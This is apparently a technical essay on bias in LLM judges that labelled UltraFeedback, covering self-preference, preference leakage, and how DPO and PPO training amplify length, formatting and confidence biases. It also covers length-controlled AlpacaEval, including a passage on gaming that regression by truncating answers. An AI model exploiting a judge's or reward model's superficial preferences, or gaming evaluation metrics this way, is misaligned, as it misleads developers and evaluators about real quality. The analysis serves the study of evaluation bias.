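GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs (94.5%) where they chose its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 pairs (42.5%) where they chose the rival's answer, a difference of 0.520.

Although 0.520 is a high score, it can't establish that GPT-4 favours itself. In the same data, people chose GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of pairs and GPT-4 chose it in 89.9%, so its win rate was only 2.3 points higher with itself as judge. Noise in people's votes also inflates this measure, as it does the similar one for length bias, and the effect is large when one side usually wins. If people pick the wrong answer in a random 10% of pairs, GPT-4's answer must be better in 97% of pairs for them to choose it in 87.6%. A perfect judge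 would then agree with people in 99.7% of the pairs where they chose GPT-4's answer but in only 22% of the others, and so would score 0.78 without any bias.

Wataoka and colleagues also suggest that a judge favours its own answers because their text is familiar to it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. Models had lower perplexity on their own answers. Four of the six open models tested preferred low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, with little difference between their own answers and those of other models. GPT-4's perplexities were not available, so nobody knows whether this explains its behaviour. If it does, the bias would extend to any model that writes like GPT-4, which is a bigger problem for UltraFeedback than GPT-4 recognising its own text.

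### Questions with a right answer

Human votes are not needed if a program can check the answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The seven models were the same for every judge, so the judges' results are comparable.

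The better a model was at a task, the better it judged answers to that task, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. Better models also preferred their own answers more, and this preference was mostly justified. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. This percentage is a poor measure of fairness, because a model whose answer is right in 95% of these pairs would score 95% by always choosing its own.

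Cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right are more revealing. In these cases, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

A formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, puts the two kinds of case together. It has three ingredients:

- *Acc* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better.
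- *LSP*, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- *ILSP*, illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its own answer is worse.

The judge votes for itself at an overall rate of Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. It deserves to win at a rate of Acc. Subtracting one from the other gives:

*bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)*

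The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly votes for its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly votes for the other answer. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge votes for it in 85% of those and in 40% of the rest. The first term is then 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 and the second is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, so the bias is 0.07. The judge's votes give it a win rate of 67%, when the correct rate is 60%.

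A positive result doesn't prove self-preference, because a judge that picks at random, and so has no preference, can produce one. Its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc. That gives a bias of 0.20 if the judge's own answers are better 30% of the time, and −0.30 if they are better 80% of the time.

### An equally wrong answer by another model

ILSP has a related problem because it covers only questions that the judge got wrong, and a judge that can't answer a question will probably also have trouble grading answers to it. The judge may accept its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when grading, in which case it would accept that answer from any model.

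To separate the two explanations, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and keep the opponent's answer the same. In the example, the judge voted for its own inferior answers 40% of the time. If it votes for other models' inferior answers 35% of the time, only the difference of 0.05 is specific to its own text. These cases are 40% of all comparisons, so the difference adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to the judge's win rate for itself. The other 0.14 of the 0.16 in unearned credit comes from poor judging.

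They applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. The table shows their results averaged over judges. The last column gives the number of results in which the excess is significantly above zero at the 5% level.

| Task | Results | Votes for own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
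| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 3 | 32.9% | −2.5 points | 1 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 38.4% | 6.6 points | 5 |
| Translation | 3 | 32.2% | 4.8 points | 3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 3 | 35.0% | 11.0 points | 3 |
| Maths (MATH500) | 11 | 39.4% | 2.0 points | 2 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 11 | 49.1% | 6.9 points | 7 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 11 | 32.7% | 4.4 points | 7 |
| News summaries (XSUM and CNN) | 4 | 48.3% | −20.7 points | 0 |
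| All | 54 | 39.5% | 2.9 points | 28 |

On average, about 7% of the original rate remains, or 12% without the news summaries. The remaining bias is concentrated in some models. Llama 3.3 70B still had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU, and Qwen2.5-72B had excesses of 19.3 points on MMLU and 20.0 on MATH500. Many of the samples are small, so a result that isn't significant is only weak evidence of no bias. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points on MATH500 just missed significance, with 29 questions.

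The GPT-4 results are the most relevant to UltraFeedback and the hardest to interpret. GPT-4's excess was −17.8 points on CNN summaries and −22.8 on XSUM. The replacement summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. A replacement had to lose to the same opponent as GPT-4's summary, but it could lose narrowly where GPT-4's lost badly, so GPT-4 may have preferred the replacements because they were better. GPT-5, another OpenAI model, decided which summaries were inferior, which adds further doubt.

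The control can also remove some of the bias that an analyst wants to find. If a judge favours familiar text and the replacements are just as familiar, the subtraction cancels the effect. Leaving out replacements from the judge's own family barely changed the results, but models from different families can also produce similar text.

Chen and colleagues had found that judges favour their own wrong answers less when they reason at length before giving a verdict. With the control in place, the evidence is mixed. With step-by-step reasoning, the excess for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points on MATH500 but fell from 10.3 to −4.8 points on MMLU.

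### Checklists and stated authorship

Many newer benchmarks have the judge mark a response against a list of yes-or-no criteria, called a rubric. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on criteria that a program can check. They measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the response had failed it. They then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses, so a judge that is equally lenient with both gets a ratio of 1.

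On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "no commas", 11 judges scored above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. The ratios were larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.78 and GPT-5 scored 20. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because its verdicts were 97% accurate overall and the ratio of two small numbers can be large. A model may also misread a task in the same way when it writes the code and when it marks it.

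HealthBench consists of medical conversations and grading criteria that are partly a matter of opinion. On it, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and rated itself about four points too high, while Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, judging its own responses more harshly than others'. The reference was a majority vote of five models that included a member of every family tested, so these figures probably understate the bias. Criteria about communication were more prone to the bias than criteria about accuracy.

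Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than with rubrics or single scores. The results of Panickssery and colleagues support this less than they seem to. When GPT-4 scored each summary separately, its preference for its own CNN summaries over GPT-3.5's was only 0.516, but that number is its score for its own summary divided by the sum of the two scores, and even a 5 against a 1 gives only 0.83. A value of 0.516 corresponds to roughly 4.3 against 4.0, which is not negligible on a five-point scale.

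A judge's preference may also depend on who it is told wrote the text. When Panickssery and colleagues labelled each XSUM summary with its author, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73. It fell to 0.32 when they swapped the labels. On the CNN summaries, swapping the labels lowered it only from 0.94 to 0.89, so the text mattered more than the label there.

To remove the effect of writing style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. Each model did this 30 times, and the models then scored their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten rated their own choices higher on average than the others'. GPT-5.5, for example, gave its own choices an average of 5.78 and the others' 4.92. But most judges rated the same few models'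 choices highly. After adjustment for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's choices, judges scored their own choices 0.18 points higher on average. Excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores reduced this difference to 0.003.

They then labelled each set of choices as the judge's own or as another model's, sometimes falsely. Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and the rest about 4.5, regardless of which model had made the choices. The experiment can't detect a preference for familiar wording, since all the models used the same sentences, but it does show why an analyst should check the annotation prompt for model names. A response can also act as a label if the model identifies itself in the text, for example as a model trained by OpenAI.

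### Models trained on the judge's output

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges also favour models trained on text the judges wrote. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers, making three "students" from each small model. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

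On AlpacaEval 2.0, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs beat one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, and in 36.8% when Gemini was. When the judge was Llama 3.3, which had trained neither model, the figure was 49.5%. If Llama 3.3 is unbiased between the two, GPT-4o favoured the model it had trained by about six percentage points, and Gemini by about 13.

Li and colleagues score a pair like this by taking each judge's win rate for its own student, subtracting the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and dividing the difference by that average. For GPT-4o's student, the average is 45.95% and the win rate GPT-4o gives it is 9.15 points higher, so the result is 9.15 / 45.95 = 19.9%. For Gemini's student, the average is 54.05% and the difference is again 9.15 points, so the result is 9.15 / 54.05 = 16.9%. The pair's score is the mean of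 the two results, 18.4%. The table averages the scores from AlpacaEval 2.0 and a second benchmark, Arena-Hard.

| Judges and their students | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −2.7% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with a large score include Gemini, so much of the effect may come from one judge. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no clear effect. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemini preferred the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's outputs to the one trained on Llama's, and did so more strongly than GPT-4o.

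Three people also compared the Mistral students on 100 questions. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's student to Gemini's in 53.0% of cases. On the same questions, GPT-4o preferred its own student in 58.4% of cases, and Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in 40.2%. The human figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so its difference from GPT-4o's figure could be due to chance, but its difference from Gemini's probably isn't.

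A later version of *Preference Leakage* concludes that the bias is stronger for smaller students and for some types of question. In the first version, the larger student had the higher score in all three pairs, so I would not rely on student size to predict the bias.

### Testing for a family effect in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback includes GPT-4 itself and two kinds of related model. GPT-3.5 belongs to the same family, while models such as Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on text from OpenAI models, mostly ones older than GPT-4. Any favouritism towards Alpaca or Vicuna would therefore have to come from a general resemblance among OpenAI models, which is a weaker link than the one in Li and colleagues' experiment.

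An analyst should keep these groups apart, because GPT-4 may favour its own responses and not the others. The comparison group should contain models with no known training on OpenAI text, such as LLaMA2-Chat. The comparison will still be imperfect because, as Pombal and colleagues point out, most models are probably related to some degree through shared training data, and there is no settled way to measure this.

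One test uses a second judge from another family to score the same responses with the same prompts. The family effect is the difference between the two judges' gaps:

*family effect = (related − unrelated, scored by GPT-4) − (related − unrelated, scored by the second judge)*

This cancels any constant severity in either judge and any real quality difference that both judges measure on the same scale. With more than two judges, the regression that Chae and colleagues used removes the same two things. It predicts the score from an effect for each judge, author and response, plus a term for whether the judge wrote the response.

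The other test replaces the second judge with reference labels from people. Here are both tests on invented average scores:

| Author | GPT-4's score | Second judge's score | People's score | Effect by second judge | Effect by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Other related models | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated models | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 | – | – |

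GPT-4 rates its own responses 0.8 points above those of unrelated models. The gap is 0.6 points when the second judge rates the responses and 0.5 when people do. Subtracting these gaps from GPT-4's gives an estimated self-preference bias of 0.2 points using the second judge and 0.3 using people. The second judge's estimate is a third too low because that judge shares some of GPT-4's preferences.

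The main weakness of a second judge is that it may share GPT-4's bias. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging, but warns that overlapping training data may leave the bias in place. A 2026 model has probably been trained on a great deal of text by GPT-4 and its successors, and may favour such text for the same reason GPT-4 did. A second judge can also make GPT-4 look more biased than it is, if it favours its own relatives and they are in the comparison group. The analyst should therefore drop those relatives' responses.

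A false effect can also appear if the two judges spread their scores differently. Suppose the related models really are 0.5 points better, but the second judge's scores are closer together and show a gap of only 0.3. An unbiased GPT-4 would then appear to favour them by 0.2. Comparing which response each judge ranks higher for the same instruction reduces this problem, though a noisier second judge will still understate the better model's lead. The two judges may also reward length or formatting differently, so the regression should include those features.

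A panel of model judges is cheaper than people but has similar limits. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its reference, and acknowledges that stronger models might be more accurate and that biases towards authority or sentiment may remain. For a dataset labelled by GPT-4, it would make sense to leave GPT-4o mini out of the panel.

Human ratings avoid the problem of shared training data, but the test needs many of them. If the difference between GPT-4's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, 400 responses from each group give a margin of error of about ±0.17, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.3 but not one of 0.1. As in the length audit, the test misses any preference that people share with GPT-4, and scores are safer than pairwise votes.

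For questions with known answers, UltraFeedback also permits a version of Roytburg and colleagues' control without any new judging. The analyst finds instructions that GPT-4 and another model both answered wrongly, then compares the truthfulness ratings GPT-4 gave the two responses. Since GPT-4 rated the responses together, differences in severity between prompts cancel out. If it consistently rates its own wrong answers higher, that suggests self-preference, but its mistakes may also be smaller or more plausible than those of a weak model. Restricting the comparison to responses that give the same wrong answer reduces this problem but leaves a much smaller sample. The test cannot measure self-preference in creative writing or advice, where there is no answer key and the judge's taste can affect the score more.

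## What models trained on the labels inherit

A chatbot trained on quality labels learns to write in the way the judge rewarded. If GPT-4 overrated the long answers in a dataset, the chatbot will probably write longer answers after training. The increase can be many times the gap in length between the dataset's preferred and rejected responses.

### How training enlarges a small gap

There are two common ways to train on preference pairs. A developer can train a reward model on them and then use reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), to make the chatbot's answers score higher. A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the chatbot from drifting into text that scores well but makes no sense. The alternative is DPO, which trains on the pairs directly. In theory, both methods lead to the same model:

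*P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(reward / β)*

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Answers with a higher reward become more likely, and a lower β makes the change larger.

The formula leads to a rough rule for how far a feature will move. Suppose that the pairs consist of the starting model's own answers, that differences in reward are small, and that length and reward are jointly normal. Training then changes the average length by the covariance of length and reward, divided by β. The average gap in length between chosen and rejected answers is about equal to that covariance, so:

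*increase in average length ≈ (average chosen length − average rejected length) / β*

With β at 0.1, a common setting, a gap of four tokens in the labels becomes an increase of about 40 tokens in the model's answers. The same rule applies to bullet points or any other feature. The rule shows why a small skew in the labels can produce a large change in behaviour, but it can't predict the effect of UltraFeedback, whose responses came from 17 other models.

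Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how answer length changed in a small open model, Pythia 2.8B. In the human-labelled HH-RLHF dataset, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. At a β of 0.1, the rule predicts an increase of 39 tokens, which would make the model's answers about 50% longer. In the experiment, the answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's after a tenth of one pass through the data, and they kept getting longer.

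Part of the excess may come from how the learned preference extends to answers unlike those in the dataset. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, *β × log(P after / P before)*. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between this reward and length for answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward for the trained model's own answers. The dataset has few answers as long as these, so it does little to teach the model where to stop.

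*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* has a more extreme example. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs cut the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three-heading responses lowered it to 4.4, since that method copies the examples. DPO instead learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and in the original pairs the chosen response always had one more heading. Real labels are never this consistent, so their effects should be smaller.

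### How much of the improvement is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the gain in reward from PPO is due to longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets, sorted the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. Any gain that disappears in this comparison came from a shift towards longer answers.

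They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a target length. Simulated human raters, built from OpenAI models, compared both kinds of trained model with the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | People | Upvotes on a website | Instructions to write good or bad answers |
| Pairs where the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
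| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate with the normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 98% for WebGPT is uncertain because the answers before and after training had few lengths in common. With a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 85%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already near the length limit, so training could gain less by making them longer.

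Some of the extra length may have been useful, so the similar win rates do not prove that the raters simply preferred long answers. When Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest, the selected answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although they were longer than those from the length-only training. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents repetition, so the model has to be more descriptive to write longer answers.

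The reward models relied on length far more than the labels justified. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer matches the label only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward had a correlation of 0.72 with length. During training, the reward models gave nearly equal scores to the two answers in most pairs. When the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually had the higher one, whether or not that matched the label. Length is easier to learn from noisy labels than quality is, so it can dominate the reward even when it explains few of the labels.

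Singhal and colleagues then removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, whatever the difference in length. On Stack, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting chatbot wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the standard PPO version in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, however, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing lengths is therefore worth trying, but it may not work.

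Park and colleagues found another sign that learning to write longer answers displaces other learning. Standard DPO reached its best win rate in the first tenth of a pass through the data. After that, its answers got longer but its win rate did not improve. When they subtracted a small penalty per token from the reward, the model kept improving and ended with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. GPT-4 was the judge, so a preference for long answers would have favoured standard DPO.

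### Tracing the bias to the labels

These experiments show how training enlarges a skew, but none of their training labels came from GPT-4. Later work looks more closely at where the bias starts.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues to make pairs that differed mainly in one of these features, then compared the verdicts of people, four reward models and three language-model judges. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The judges picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time.

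All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. In the experiment, the reward models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time. When only one response had jargon, the training labels favoured it 54.4% of the time, but the reward models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the jargon test pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between feature and preference in the test pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for one of the reward models.

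People also preferred most of the list versions, so the 89.5% for lists is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. A skew in the data doesn't prove that the data caused the models' skew, which could also come from the language models they were initialised from.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterexamples to repair the bias. Where neither response in a training pair had a given feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to include it and kept the original chosen response as the winner. Further training on these pairs cut the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, without lowering overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The response with the feature loses in every added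 pair, so the method teaches the model to penalise the feature even where people like it.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* isolates the effect of the labels better. It took pairs of answers from two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and labelled them in two ways. One set of labels always marked the larger model's answer as better, and the other came from GPT-4o. The two sets agreed on 80.5% of pairs. The same starting model wrote answers about 200 characters longer after DPO training on GPT-4o's labels than after DPO training on the other set.

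Since the prompts and answers were the same, the difference very probably came from the labels. The paper calls length bias the likely cause, but that is less certain, since GPT-4o may also have preferred some longer answers because they were better. The two models had similar average scores on 11 benchmarks, 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the simple rule, so the extra length brought no clear benefit there.

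*BiasScope* (2026) found that DPO on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback's pairs made models worse at choosing the better answer on RewardBench, whereas training on pairs that Qwen2.5-72B had altered to include known biases reduced their errors. This suggests that some of UltraFeedback's preferences are misleading, but it doesn't identify which ones. The altered pairs may also have helped simply because they were better practice for the test.

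An inherited bias can also work against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models compare wrong answers to maths problems with correct ones, which were either concise or verbose. An older model favoured verbosity. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised verbosity so much that they were less accurate when the correct answer was verbose.

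### When removing one bias strengthens another

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers may add a length penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can then reinforce more strongly another feature the reward model also favours.

Removing the reward for one feature can change how much training raises another, because the features are correlated. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for each standard deviation of length and 0.1 for each standard deviation of confidence. Confident answers tend to be shorter, because hedging takes words, so suppose the correlation is −0.5. With β at 0.1, training raises confidence by (0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1) / 0.1 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises by 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 standard deviation, because training no longer favours longer answers,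 which tend to be less confident.

To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback's prompts, with rewards from a recent Skywork reward model and either no length penalty or one of two sizes of penalty. They ran each version four times. The table compares no penalty with the largest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
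| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and flattery did not change significantly. The penalty caused the damage, because training without it left confidence and trivia accuracy at the starting model's level.

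It is less clear that the extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and shorter answers may have left out useful reasoning. The penalty may also have been unnecessary. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the same Skywork model, and several of the newer ones already penalised verbosity. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models were 22.6% less accurate on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, which supports the idea that training could exploit confidence.

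A better score on a fixed set of answers doesn't show that a bias has been repaired. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can look identical on such a set, even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in what the model writes after training. They also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found too little reported about the trained models' other behaviour to show that any of the methods had worked. The same caution applies to post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a reward model's scores after training.

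### Grading a model with the judge that trained it

Using GPT-4 both to label the training data and to grade the trained model makes the test circular. If training on GPT-4's labels makes a chatbot's answers longer but no better, and GPT-4 overrates length, it will score those answers higher, as it did with the prompt that only added words. The developer will then conclude that training worked. Preference leakage, a judge's tendency to favour models trained on text it wrote, can add to the error.

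UltraFeedback's evaluation used GPT-4 both to label training data and to judge the resulting model. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4's labels, mixed with other preference data, and used it with PPO to improve a chatbot named UltraLM-13B. GPT-4 then compared the chatbot with older OpenAI models on three sets of prompts. The chatbot's average win rate rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, while its average score on tests with an answer key rose from 63.3% to 64.3%. Preference training mainly aims to make answers more useful, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that GPT-4 was wrong, but most of the evidence for improvement comes from GPT-4's own judgement.

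The three students who checked GPT-4's verdicts judged a sample of these comparisons. Cui and colleagues dropped the pairs on which all three disagreed and had Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judge the remaining 266. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained chatbot.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
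| People | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |

The averages for GPT-4 and people differ by only three points, but GPT-4 gave the chatbot a win rate 14.7 points higher than people did on UltraChat and 11.0 points lower on Evol-Instruct. Ties do not explain these differences, since counting each tie as half a win still leaves gaps of 13.5 and 15.4 points in the same directions.

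The percentages imply samples of only 82 pairs from UltraChat and 91 from Evol-Instruct. The gaps in wins are therefore 12 and 10 pairs, and chance could explain much of either gap. The evidence of a real difference is stronger for losses on Evol-Instruct, where GPT-4 judged 31 pairs to be losses and people judged 13 to be.

Circularity would produce the UltraChat result, but the Evol-Instruct result is the reverse, possibly because GPT-4 judged reasoning poorly. An expert worked out the correct answers to the reasoning questions in the sample. Verdicts based on those answers closely matched the human verdicts and showed that GPT-4 had given the chatbot too many losses. To show that training had exploited GPT-4's preferences, Cui and colleagues would also have needed human verdicts on the chatbot from before training. A larger improvement in GPT-4's verdicts than in the human verdicts would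 be evidence of exploitation.

Switching to another judge does not reliably solve the problem. Claude did not label UltraFeedback, but the win rate it gave the chatbot on UltraChat was 27.2 points higher than the one people gave, a larger error than GPT-4's.

### What to check before and after training

Before training, a developer should find out which judge made the labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in all but one, Skywork. The developer should then measure the gaps in length and formatting between the chosen and rejected responses in the exact pairs used for training, because filtering for high scores can widen these gaps. Dividing each gap by β gives a rough indication of which tendencies training could amplify.

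A small trial before full training can remove much of the guesswork about its effects. The developer has the starting model write, say, 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and keeps the answer to each prompt that the reward model scores highest. If the selected answers are much longer or more confident than the average answer, full training will probably make the model's answers longer or more confident too. A developer who plans to use DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model, would have to train one on the same pairs for this trial or do a short DPO run instead.

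After training, the old and new models should answer the same unseen prompts so that their answers can be compared on length, formatting, stated confidence, flattery, and accuracy on questions that have an answer key. Versions saved during training can show whether quality stopped improving while length kept rising, as in the experiment by Park and colleagues. Human judges should compare some of the old and new answers, including pairs of similar length. If the new model wins overall but not at similar lengths, its advantage depends on length, though some of the extra text may be useful.

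### Separating the labels from other causes

Longer answers after training do not prove that the labels were biased. The starting model may already have been wordy, and comparing the old and new answers will show whether it was. The training method may also contribute. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is itself sensitive to length, and reports that a modified version shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

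The best evidence would come from changing only the labels. A developer could train the same starting model on the same pairs with GPT-4's labels, with human labels and with labels from coin flips, repeating each run several times. Here is an invented result:

| Labels | Average length of answers |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 200 words |
| Coin flips | 210 words |
| People | 240 words |
| GPT-4 | 290 words |

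Coin flips carry no information about quality or length, so the training method accounts for the first 10 words of added length. Human labels add 30 more, and GPT-4's labels add another 50 beyond that. Those 50 words are the best estimate of what the model inherited from the judge's bias. If the model had also reached 290 words with human labels, the increase could not be attributed to GPT-4's labels in particular.

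Noise in the human labels can inflate the estimate, as it can in the audits, but here it does so by weakening every preference the model learns from those labels. Having several people label each pair and using the majority vote reduces this problem. Repeating the experiment with another starting model and another training method would show whether the 50-word figure depends on either.

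## Adjusting for bias without human labels

An analyst with only the released scores can't measure the judge's bias, because there are no human verdicts to compare them with. But the analyst can still estimate what the results would be if the responses had the same length and format. The best-known method was built for AlpacaEval, which compares every model with the same baseline.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

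Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction:

*P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + ψ × g)*

σ turns any number into a probability, as in Chatbot Arena's style control. The model term, θ, is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. In the length term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, s is the standard deviation of this difference, and φ is the weight on length. In the instruction term, g is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison with this model.

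The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A length difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so beyond two standard deviations extra length has little further effect on the prediction.

Dubois and colleagues estimate g once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the older models' results. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero for every instruction and average the predicted probabilities.

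In one example comparison, the instruction term is zero, the model term is −0.4 and φ is 0.9. The model's answer is about 0.7 standard deviations longer than the baseline's, and tanh(0.7) is about 0.6. The terms add up to −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.14, so the model's predicted probability of winning is σ(0.14), or about 53%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.4), or about 40%.

A developer can game this regression by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except where the answer is much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model then loses whenever its answer is short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled one was 25.9%. To limit this, they add a small penalty on the size of φ, so that the regression attributes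 poor results to the model term first. The penalty cut the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and had almost no effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated. A released dataset can have the same problem by accident if a weak model often stops after a few words.

### How well the length control worked

The first test was whether a model could still raise its win rate just by writing more. The table adds other models and length-controlled win rates to Dubois and colleagues' comparison of concise and detailed prompts.

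| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% |

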